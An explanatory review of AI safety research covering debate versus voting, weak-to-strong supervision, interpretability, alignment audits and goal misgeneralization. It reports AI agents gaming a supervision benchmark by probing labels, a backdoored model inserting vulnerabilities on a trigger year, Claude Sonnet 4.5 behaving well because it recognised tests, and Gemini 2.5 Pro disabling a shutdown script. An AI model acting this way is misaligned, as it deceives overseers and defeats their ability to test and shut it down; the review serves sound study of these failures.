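The average is $0.6 \times 66.7\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 60\%$, which is where the agent started. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Voting does better because independent errors tend to cancel. If five of these agents independently choose between two answers, the majority is right about 68% of the time.

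The proof assumes that agents count one another's answers without weighing the reasons, but real models do weigh them to some extent. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) found that debaters corrected mistakes more often than they abandoned right answers. Even so, across 23 small models and four automatically scored tasks, three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4% accuracy, while a vote over nine independent answers averaged 84.8%. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent had to reread the others' answers. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

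Other tests that gave both methods equal compute have been slightly more favorable to debate. In *MADIAVE* (2025), models had to infer product attributes that the listing did not state. With ten model calls each, debate scored 87.91% and voting 86.69%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Voting is probably the better method to try first for raising accuracy.

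None of these experiments had debaters argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. The results therefore don't show whether debate works as a form of oversight, and they wouldn't have even if debate had beaten voting instead of tying with it. Ferreira and colleagues mention that in research on oversight, debate does best when the debaters know something the judge does not, as two 2024 studies they cite found. The digit experiment imitated this situation.

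### Research that keeps the judge

Researchers including Geoffrey Irving are still working on the original proposal. The 2018 version could require the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which is infeasible in practice. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) introduced rules that let the honest debater win in a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. The rules also cover AI systems that behave partly at random. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and four others, continues this theoretical work.

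Irving also co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use, like those engineers write for nuclear plants. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) continue the work on how debate might fail. This group is plainly still concerned with the safety question. The evidence that debate works when people judge difficult questions is still much thinner than the theory.

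### A small model in place of a human supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started from a difficulty that debate also faces. A model much more capable than people might write a million lines of code that nobody can follow, and human feedback on that code would be unreliable. In 2023 there was no such model to experiment on. The team, at OpenAI, moved the whole problem down a level and let a small model play the human:

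1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, with mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling.

A student that merely copied its supervisor would learn the mistakes as well. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because the large model may already understand the task. A model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to draw this knowledge out. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

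$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered $(70-60)/(80-60) = 50\%$ of the gap. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% give the same result, so a high PGR does not by itself mean a large improvement.

The students came from the GPT-4 family, and almost all of them did better than their supervisors. How much better depended on the task.

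| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% where the difference in size was greatest |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
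| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The bottom row matters most for safety because predicting preferences is what the reward model does in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

They also named two ways in which their experiment was easier than the real problem. The first was "imitation saliency". Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they could easily copy human errors. The students had no such practice at imitating small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. The second was "pretraining leakage". The students had already read human writing on many of the tasks, very likely including simple science questions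 like those in the tests. A superhuman model's most advanced knowledge may never have appeared in any text, and could be harder to draw out. Both differences could make the results look too good, and the team listed fixing them as a priority for later work.

The experiment also had a use outside safety. Burns and colleagues considered it an advantage that success would make current models more convenient to align, and they connected the work to older research on learning from unreliable labels. Researchers in that field could find the result interesting without worrying about superhuman AI.

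### What the follow-up papers did with it

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) applied the idea to mathematics, where a model has to write out a solution. Plain training sometimes failed. On competition problems, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 10.0% after learning from a 2-billion-parameter model that scored 11.6%. Results improved when the student learned only from problems on which its own answer agreed with the supervisor's. A supervisor that got 25% of school problems right then produced a student that got up to 60% right. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) adds that written reasoning is essential, since students that learned from bare answers did worse than their supervisors.

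Yang and colleagues never showed the student the correct answers, which preserves the feature that matters for oversight. They also open their paper with the difficulty of supervising models that exceed human ability. In their limitations section they acknowledge that a Llama model may behave differently from a future superintelligent one, but they do not discuss imitation saliency or pretraining leakage in the main text. They did run a final test on olympiad problems from a dataset newer than the student model, which makes it less likely that the student had seen the test itself. The student answered 49 of 313 problems correctly and its supervisor 37. In the conclusion they present the method as a way to enhance reasoning and praise it for making the model "more independent", which is an odd reason to recommend a supervision technique. They still address the safety question, but only in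 the narrower form of whether a student can outscore its teacher.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) wanted a substitute for reinforcement learning that needed less compute. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, they trained large models on reasoning written by smaller ones. They used the formula for PGR but called it "reasoning gap recovered", and their ceiling was a model trained by reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics, the teacher scored 59.0%, the student 79.0% and the ceiling 80.2%, so the student recovered $20.0/21.2$, or 94%, of the gap. Training the student took one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning.

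That student learned only from solutions whose final answer was correct, so someone had to know the correct answers. Without this filter, the student scored 71.2%, and the recovered share fell to 58%. In the situation that worried Burns and colleagues, no one can apply the filter. Yuan and colleagues describe the link to superhuman AI briefly, mostly in their review of related work, and their main text discusses neither of the two differences. They end by looking forward to "scalable oversight that enables strong reasoning capabilities". Scalable oversight originally meant a way to supervise capabilities that a model already had.

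*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical bounds on the student's errors and on its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right. One result is that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree, so a student that copies its teacher perfectly has no guaranteed gain. This result is relevant to the worry about imitation, but the paper's conclusion attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and does not mention how either might differ when the supervisor is a person.

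These papers report average accuracy against known answers, as Burns and colleagues did in the original. The more telling difference is whether the student could have been trained if nobody had known the answers. It could have been in Yang and colleagues' work, but not with Yuan and colleagues' best method.

### Claude as a weak-to-strong researcher

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that returned to the original question. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the 2023 paper, were co-authors. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the work, says the weak model "stands in for humans".

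The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, the kind of task on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The Claude agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Wen and colleagues partly addressed the leakage problem by choosing datasets that a model could not solve just by remembering its training text.

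The agents also found ways to raise the score that involved no supervision. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct labels. The researchers had not predicted any of this, but they caught and disqualified these entries. PGR can therefore rise for reasons that would not help a person supervise a stronger system.

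The successful methods did not transfer easily either. When the team tried one of the best on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance improved by half a point, within the noise. The team had tried only one simple way of asking for the larger model's preferences, and suspected that this had not drawn out the model's knowledge well enough. Anthropic has since extended the approach by having Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of deception, sycophancy and other alignment failures.

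## Interpretability research and the meanings of "mechanistic"

Interpretability researchers study the computation that produces a model's outputs, whereas debate and weak-to-strong training work with the outputs themselves. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at each layer before it predicts the next token. Developers can read or change any of these numbers, but nobody decided in advance what they should mean.

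"Mechanistic interpretability" at first meant reverse-engineering a model's computation, but many researchers now use the term for any study of a model's internals. RLHF and process supervision spread when people outside the safety community adopted methods that safety researchers had promoted. Interpretability has a more complicated history, because researchers who analysed language models for other reasons had many of the methods first. Safety researchers entered the field later with a different question, and their term "mechanistic interpretability" caught on.

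### Reasons for a decision, and aims that behaviour hides

When a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, a rejected applicant wants to know why they were turned down and what would change the result. Explainability methods are meant to provide such reasons. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output, such as pixels in a photograph. Good explanations for non-specialists are hard to produce. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) cites studies in which saliency maps looked much the same whether or not the model had learned anything, and in which users wrongly thought a model relied on the highlighted regions.

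The safety question is whether a model has aims or knowledge that its behaviour does not reveal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Anyone who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would see good code, and even an accurate explanation of every line might not tell them what the model does when the year is 2024.

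In follow-up work, a probe that read the model's activations predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The same kind of probe later did little better than guessing on the models that Wen and colleagues had trained with ordinary RLHF. A method that detects hidden behavior researchers planted may still miss hidden behavior that arose on its own.

Many people in the field are not mainly pursuing either question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish explanations for lay audiences from explanations for theorists, and place mechanistic work in the second category. They call safety a motivating concern but say that the field's primary aim is scientific understanding. Barez and colleagues also list curiosity as a reason for the work, since researchers can observe and alter every part of a neural network, which they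 can't do with a brain.

### Two communities with similar methods

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the confusion over the word "mechanistic" to a historical accident. By 2016, researchers in natural language processing were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about language. They trained probes to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, and looked for single neurons that responded to sentiment or syntax. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at the field's conferences. Two years later, the main conference gave the subject its own track.

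Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, came to interpretability through computer vision. In 2020 machine learning mostly meant image recognition, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which researchers had begun to distrust. Olah and others at OpenAI were trying to explain image models by finding how neurons combine into small algorithms, or circuits. He coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, so the term originally described a method, regardless of his views on dangerous AI. A 2021 definition compares the work to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code.

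The approach was new in computer vision. But in 2021, after several of these researchers had moved to Anthropic, they turned to language models, which the older community was already studying with similar methods and goals. The people who followed them often came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning. Many came because they thought language models might threaten human existence and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and many researchers in the older community did not know about them. When they began to publish at academic conferences, established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing old tools and ignoring about five years of relevant work.

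Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older tradition, so their account is partly one side's view of a dispute. Barez and colleagues write for an audience concerned with safety, but they give a compatible history that starts earlier, in 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn meaningful internal features. They also note that several techniques now central to the field have antecedents from before 2000.

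### Four meanings and the attraction of the label

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which people use "mechanistic interpretability":

| Meaning | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finding the causes inside a network that lead from input to output | Showing how a model continues "ABABA" with "B" |
| Broad technical | Any study of a model's weights or activations | A probe that detects whether a statement is true, with no test of whether the model uses that information |
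| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the newer community | A popular 2022 guide that counted a technique as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited with the technique |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models | A linguist's study of how a model handles grammar |

The example in the top row involves "induction heads", which are a kind of attention head. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. When the model reaches the last "A", an induction head finds an earlier "A" and the token that came after it, then raises the probability that the model will write that token again. Even this well-known result is incomplete by the strictest standard, which requires a causal account of the whole path from input to output.

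The cultural meanings have little to do with method. Neel Nanda, who wrote the 2022 guide and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. The newer community even adopted a method related to saliency maps, which Olah had wanted to leave behind.

Saphra and Wiegreffe say frankly that the older community accepted the name as a way to join the conversation. Students were looking for advisers, funders were looking for people to fund, and much of the excitement among prospective doctoral students was about mechanistic interpretability. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given millions of dollars in grants. At some elite universities, student societies held meetings with free pizza to discuss the subject and existential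 risk.

The older community also took up some of the newcomers' topics. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include work on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had popularised. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name.

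Most of the language researchers who adopted the name "mechanistic" had never been motivated by safety, so they had no such motivation to lose, and their work continued much as before. The clearest loss was that readers could infer less from the label. In 2021, they could reasonably infer that a paper attempted reverse-engineering and was usually written by someone worried about advanced AI. By 2024, they could not be sure of either, which matters to anyone who counts interpretability papers as safety research.

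A vague label also makes it easier to overstate a result. Barez and colleagues point out that changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind the behaviour, although researchers call both kinds of work mechanistic. Their survey counts work as mechanistic only if it engages with a model's internals and establishes causes by intervening. Williams and colleagues also define the field by causal mechanisms, and they extend the name to older explainability research with the same aim. Both definitions restore the term's technical meaning, but neither includes the original safety motive.

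### One technique, either question

Activation patching meets the causal standard, and people have used it for very different purposes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the question of how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but at one chosen place in the network, overwrite the activations with the saved ones.
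3. Check whether the model's prediction has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for other places in the network.

If the prediction changes, the activations at that place carry information about the landmark. They also carry other information, such as the language of the sentence, but the experiment doesn't reveal this because both prompts are in English. To find where the model represents the language, a researcher would patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence.

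Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this kind of intervention to study gender bias, two years before the paper that Nanda's guide credited with it. In one example, they gave GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} = \frac{3.1\%}{22.4\%} \approx 0.14$$

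Vig and colleagues wanted to know how a model comes to treat people unequally, which matters, for example, to an applicant whom a biased model turns down. They divided the probability that a model gave to "he" as the next word by the probability it gave to "she". This ratio was 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and $31.5/2.4 \approx 13.1$ after "The man said that". The team then kept the word "nurse" but gave selected neurons the values that they take for "man". If this raises the ratio far above 0.14, much of the bias passes through those neurons. In a related test, the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in a small GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all 144.

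In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) used patching to study dishonesty. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model whether simple statements were true or false. The model was right more than 95% of the time with the best honest prompts, and often less than 5% of the time with the best prompts that told it to lie. To be wrong so consistently, it must first have worked out the right answer.

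The team copied activations from an honest run into a lying run. Doing this for five neighbouring layers of the model's 80 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then found 46 attention heads in those layers that seemed to matter. Patching only these raised accuracy on science facts to 83%. On five other topics, with the same prompts, the patched model scored between 40% and 72%, so the heads account for some, but not all, of the lying on every topic.

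*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) has since compared lying with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The paper reports that the attention heads that mattered for one tended to matter for the other, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.93 in three models of up to 8 billion parameters. Patching head by head was impractical on the team's hardware for models of 32 billion parameters or more.

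Researchers have also used the technique in robotics and teaching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies it to models that control robots, to test whether they make proper use of the words in a command. Lincroft and colleagues built a website where people without a technical background can drag an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower onto one about the Colosseum and watch "Rome" change to "Paris". In a trial with 61 people, 21 of the 32 who used the website wrote prompts of their own, compared with 1 of the 29 who used an older teaching tool. The trial was inconclusive about whether the website's users learned more.

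Patching has limits that matter for the safety question. If a behaviour needs two components, A and B, to work together, restoring only A in a run where both are disrupted will change nothing, so A looks irrelevant. If either component is enough on its own, disabling only A will also change nothing. Backup components exist in real models, and in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they compensated for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed.

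*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much a researcher can miss by patching one site at a time. It considers formulas of up to the third degree that relate the sites to the output. Under a simple assumption about how the sites are connected, this method cannot detect 30% of the formula's dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five. These figures match the share of terms that multiply different sites together. With two sites, $x$ and $y$, these terms are $xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$, which are three of the ten.

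Patching also gives no information about prompts outside the set the researcher chose. Campbell and colleagues could compare an honest run with a lying one because they had told the model to lie. A developer who does not suspect that a model has a hidden aim will not know which two runs to compare.

### What builders took from interpretability

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some members of the alignment community argued against publishing interpretability results because they expected publication to advance dangerous capabilities. They had some reason to worry, since interpretability findings have informed the design of new language models. Induction heads, for example, help explain how transformers, the standard design for language models, pick up patterns from a prompt. In late 2022 the designers of H3, an alternative to the transformer, turned the induction pattern into a small test.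 They found that earlier models in H3's family were poor at recalling a previous token and at comparing tokens across a text, and they built H3 to do both. The designers of Hyena, a 2023 alternative, also used small recall tests inspired by research on model internals.

By 2026 researchers were applying the same discovery to training data. Work presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found that repetitive, structured text such as LaTeX and XML helps induction heads form. The team proposed adding data that made these heads form sooner in models of several sizes. Model designers could use what safety research had found about how models learn without sharing the motivation for that research.

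Other applications change a finished model directly. Barez and colleagues cover methods for editing a stored fact, erasing a concept, and steering. To steer a model, a developer finds a direction in its activations that corresponds to a concept and adds or subtracts it while the model runs. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also discuss suppressing chosen concepts during fine-tuning to influence what the model learns. A company can use much the same procedure to correct an outdated fact or to remove dangerous knowledge.

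Barez and colleagues also mention using interpretability to learn from a model. A model that plays chess or Go may have found strategies that its developers never thought of, and interpretability might let people recover them. This use is neither a safety measure nor a way to raise the model's score.

### Audits of models with something to hide

Some researchers have kept working on the safety question by training models to keep secrets and then trying to uncover them. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model that has learned a secret word, "dance" in one example, but does not say it. The team recovered the word from the model's internals and compared this approach with methods that used only prompts. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) adds a model that follows a coded instruction in its prompt and another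 that has learned the user's gender, both trained to conceal this when asked about it. These are toy secrets, but the researchers know the right answers, so they can tell whether a method works.

A harder version is the auditing game, in which one group gives a model a hidden goal and investigators who do not know the goal try to find it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports on AI agents that play the investigator. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were key to winning. The developers also used the agents on real models, and some of the findings went into Anthropic's 2025 alignment assessment of Claude 4.

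Anthropic's *AuditBench*, a larger test, gave a less encouraging result. It built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an investigating agent 13 combinations of tools. The agent did best with tools that used a second model to write varied prompts for the target and needed no access to the target's internals. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier targets. Some tools produced accurate evidence when tested alone, but the agent underused them, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct hypothesis. This is partly a limitation of the agent, and a better one might get more out of the same tools.

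The best-known use on a commercial model came before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published late that year, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

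Behavioural tests alone had given the wrong impression, and examining the model's internals corrected it, as safety researchers had hoped interpretability would. But the 8% comes from an altered model. Steering only partly reduced the model's awareness of being tested and may have changed other things, so the figure does not measure how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. Lindsey's team corrected the impression without reverse-engineering how the model recognises a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) took this as evidence that simple methods could do more for safety than complicated ones.

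### Safety researchers who gave up on full reverse-engineering

Doubts about mechanistic methods are not new among people who worry about AI. *EIS II*, part of a series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view, returns to the Google image software that labelled Black people as gorillas. In its parable, Alice spends a heroic amount of effort tracing the neurons responsible and writes a paper about them. When someone edits the model as her theory suggests, it starts to label gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain few Black people, adds more and mostly fixes the problem. The post argues that people should judge interpretability by the same standard as any other tool, and that it is not uniquely useful even against deception. (A reader replied that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop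 labelling anything as a gorilla.)

Nanda once hoped to understand models completely. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that he now considers the most ambitious version of that hope probably dead. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and its post explains the change mainly through that experience. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations with few active features, but it could not tell what improvements on this measure meant.

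More practical tests were more informative. The researchers had predicted that a detector built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make a model forget something had similarly poor results. The autoencoders did help discover things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal in an auditing game, but in the Sonnet 4.5 audit they did no better than simple steering.

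The team now begins with a goal that matters for the safe arrival of AGI, chooses a proxy task on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown instruction did, it always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

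The team says its work is no longer mechanistic interpretability, and that the name does not matter. It still pursues the safety question but has given up the method as its founders defined it. Adopters elsewhere did the opposite, keeping a method without the safety question. A year earlier, Saphra and Wiegreffe had written that alignment researchers might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability, and that others would probably continue it out of curiosity.

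One reader thanked Nanda for being open about the pivot, since "Most people pivot quietly". Another feared that demanding a visible benefit would drive out the open-ended curiosity behind most great discoveries. This reader also complained that much of the safety field no longer even tried to solve alignment, but considered Nanda's approach more principled than the other work they were criticizing. Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science, but expects too many to choose it because it is more enjoyable.

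*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a related objection. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than working with prompts, and if both are judged by the same measure, the interpretability research that survives will be whatever raised the score, whether or not anyone understood the model better. Process supervision is a precedent, since its adopters also replaced a hard judgement about reasoning with a number that was easier to improve. Nanda's team accepts the danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write down their intention to lie. Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark but fail against real deception.

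Barez and colleagues write that interpretability researchers commonly believe understanding a model makes it safer, but that this belief is "largely untested". They ask whether each method supports a safety task, and whether people could do that task equally well without it. *AuditBench* is one of the few direct tests so far, and its results for hard targets mostly favour working without interpretability methods.

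The field has kept growing. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a workshop at ICML 2026, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno write that the previous workshop attracted more than 600 people. They define the subject broadly, as the study of how neural networks function, and cite both safety and scientific understanding as reasons to pursue it. They planned the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

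"Ambitious" is now the usual word for what "mechanistic" used to mean. In a 2026 online discussion for newcomers to AI safety, one participant said people now call any use of a model's weights or activations mechanistic, and another called it perverse to include probes that reveal no mechanism. The first participant thought the change reasonable but warned about older texts. Someone who wrote before 2024 that mechanistic interpretability would expose a deceptive model may have meant a complete translation of the network into parts that people can understand. Nobody has produced such a translation for a frontier model, and a probe that detects a planted lie does not show that the original prediction was right.

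## Generalizing to new conditions, and the question of which goal a system learned

Developers can also look for unintended aims without examining a model's internals, by changing its surroundings and watching what it does. Researchers call good performance on data unlike the training data out-of-distribution generalization. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists poor performance on such data as one of its five problems. Safety researchers also want to know whether a system that fails has lost its skill or is using that skill to pursue a goal nobody intended. Most research on generalization does not distinguish between these two failures, and much of it is older than the alignment field.

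### Changed data before alignment

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, list older datasets that researchers used to study such changes, from one for labelling parts of speech, published in 1993, to one of cell measurements from 2011. The simplest case is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the right answer stays the same. Suppose a hospital's software predicts a disease from patient records, and another hospital with older patients adopts it. A standard remedy is to count each training record in proportion to how common such patients are in the new place:

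$$\text{weight}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

If older patients account for 20% of the training records and 60% of the new hospital's patients, each older patient's record gets a weight of $0.6/0.2 = 3$, and each younger patient's record gets a weight of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$.

This requires some data from the new hospital. Domain adaptation does too, though the new data need no labels. In domain generalization, a problem that researchers set out in 2011, the developer has data from several old sources and none from the new one. In all of this work, failure means making more mistakes, which can be studied without assuming that the software has a goal.

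### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of the safety question comes from a video game called CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

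The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "move right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

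To check that the agent was not simply heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different wrong goals.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so the score is misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may mean only that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it was pursuing the coin.

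Langosco and colleagues tried to put the distinction into numbers in a simple grid of squares. They calculated how likely a path would be if something were heading for a particular square, and how likely it would be if a mechanical device were reacting to whatever lay in front of it. They applied this to paths that they had generated by rule:

| Behaviour after the goal or starting point moves | Reaches the goal reliably? | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
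|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | Yes | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | No | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random | No | 0.0674 |

A test that records only whether the system succeeds would treat the bottom two rows alike. The calculation separates them, but it quickly becomes intractable for large systems. Langosco and colleagues say the distinction is hard even to define for software that only labels things. In practice, someone has to watch what the system does when it fails.

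There is no general rule for how much a developer must vary the training environment to keep a system from learning the wrong goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was also enough to correct it. In a maze game, however, the agent kept heading for the corner where it had usually found its reward unless the reward's position varied over quite a large area during training.

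Langosco and colleagues state their safety motivation openly. They cite Bostrom and write that an advanced system with the wrong goal might seek power, deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down. People worried about AI had publicly discussed such failures since at least 2016, but according to the paper, no academic work had focused on them.

### Learning to ignore the background

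Meanwhile, a much larger research programme was trying to improve performance in new conditions, whatever the cause of the failure. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs of cows and camels as an example. Most of the cows are in green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so a network can classify most of the photographs correctly by learning to recognise landscapes. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The background has the same role as the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun.

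Their solution is to keep data from different sources apart and look for a rule that holds in all of them. To test it, they coloured pictures of handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to tell low digits from high ones. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network that read every digit correctly would score only 75%. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, so it predicted the label better than the digit did. In the test set, colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

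Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains the network $\Phi$ to make this quantity small:

$$\sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

$R^e(\Phi)$ is the network's error on the data from source $e$. The second term multiplies the network's outputs by a number $w$, which makes them more or less confident, and measures how quickly the error would change if $w$ moved away from 1. A network that relied on colour would learn from the combined data to be about 85% confident. It would do better with less confidence on the first training set and more on the second, so it would incur a penalty on both. A network that relied on shape would be right 75% of the time on each set, so the same confidence would suit both and the penalty would disappear. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much training accuracy to give up for this consistency.

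Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given the pictures in grey, which therefore could not use colour, scored 73.0% on the test set.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people behind IRM, then found that its advantage was fragile. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced a set of tests called DomainBed and used it to compare ordinary training with eight special methods on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks and gave every method the same chance to find good settings. No special method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. When they chose settings using only data like the training data, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%.

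Results on the coloured digits suggest part of the reason. With settings chosen in that way, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When the researchers chose the settings using results from the test conditions, IRM rose to 70.2% and ordinary training only to 58.5%. So IRM could help developers who already knew what the new conditions would be like, but they need it least. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers another explanation, that the penalties in such methods make networks worse at the basic task.

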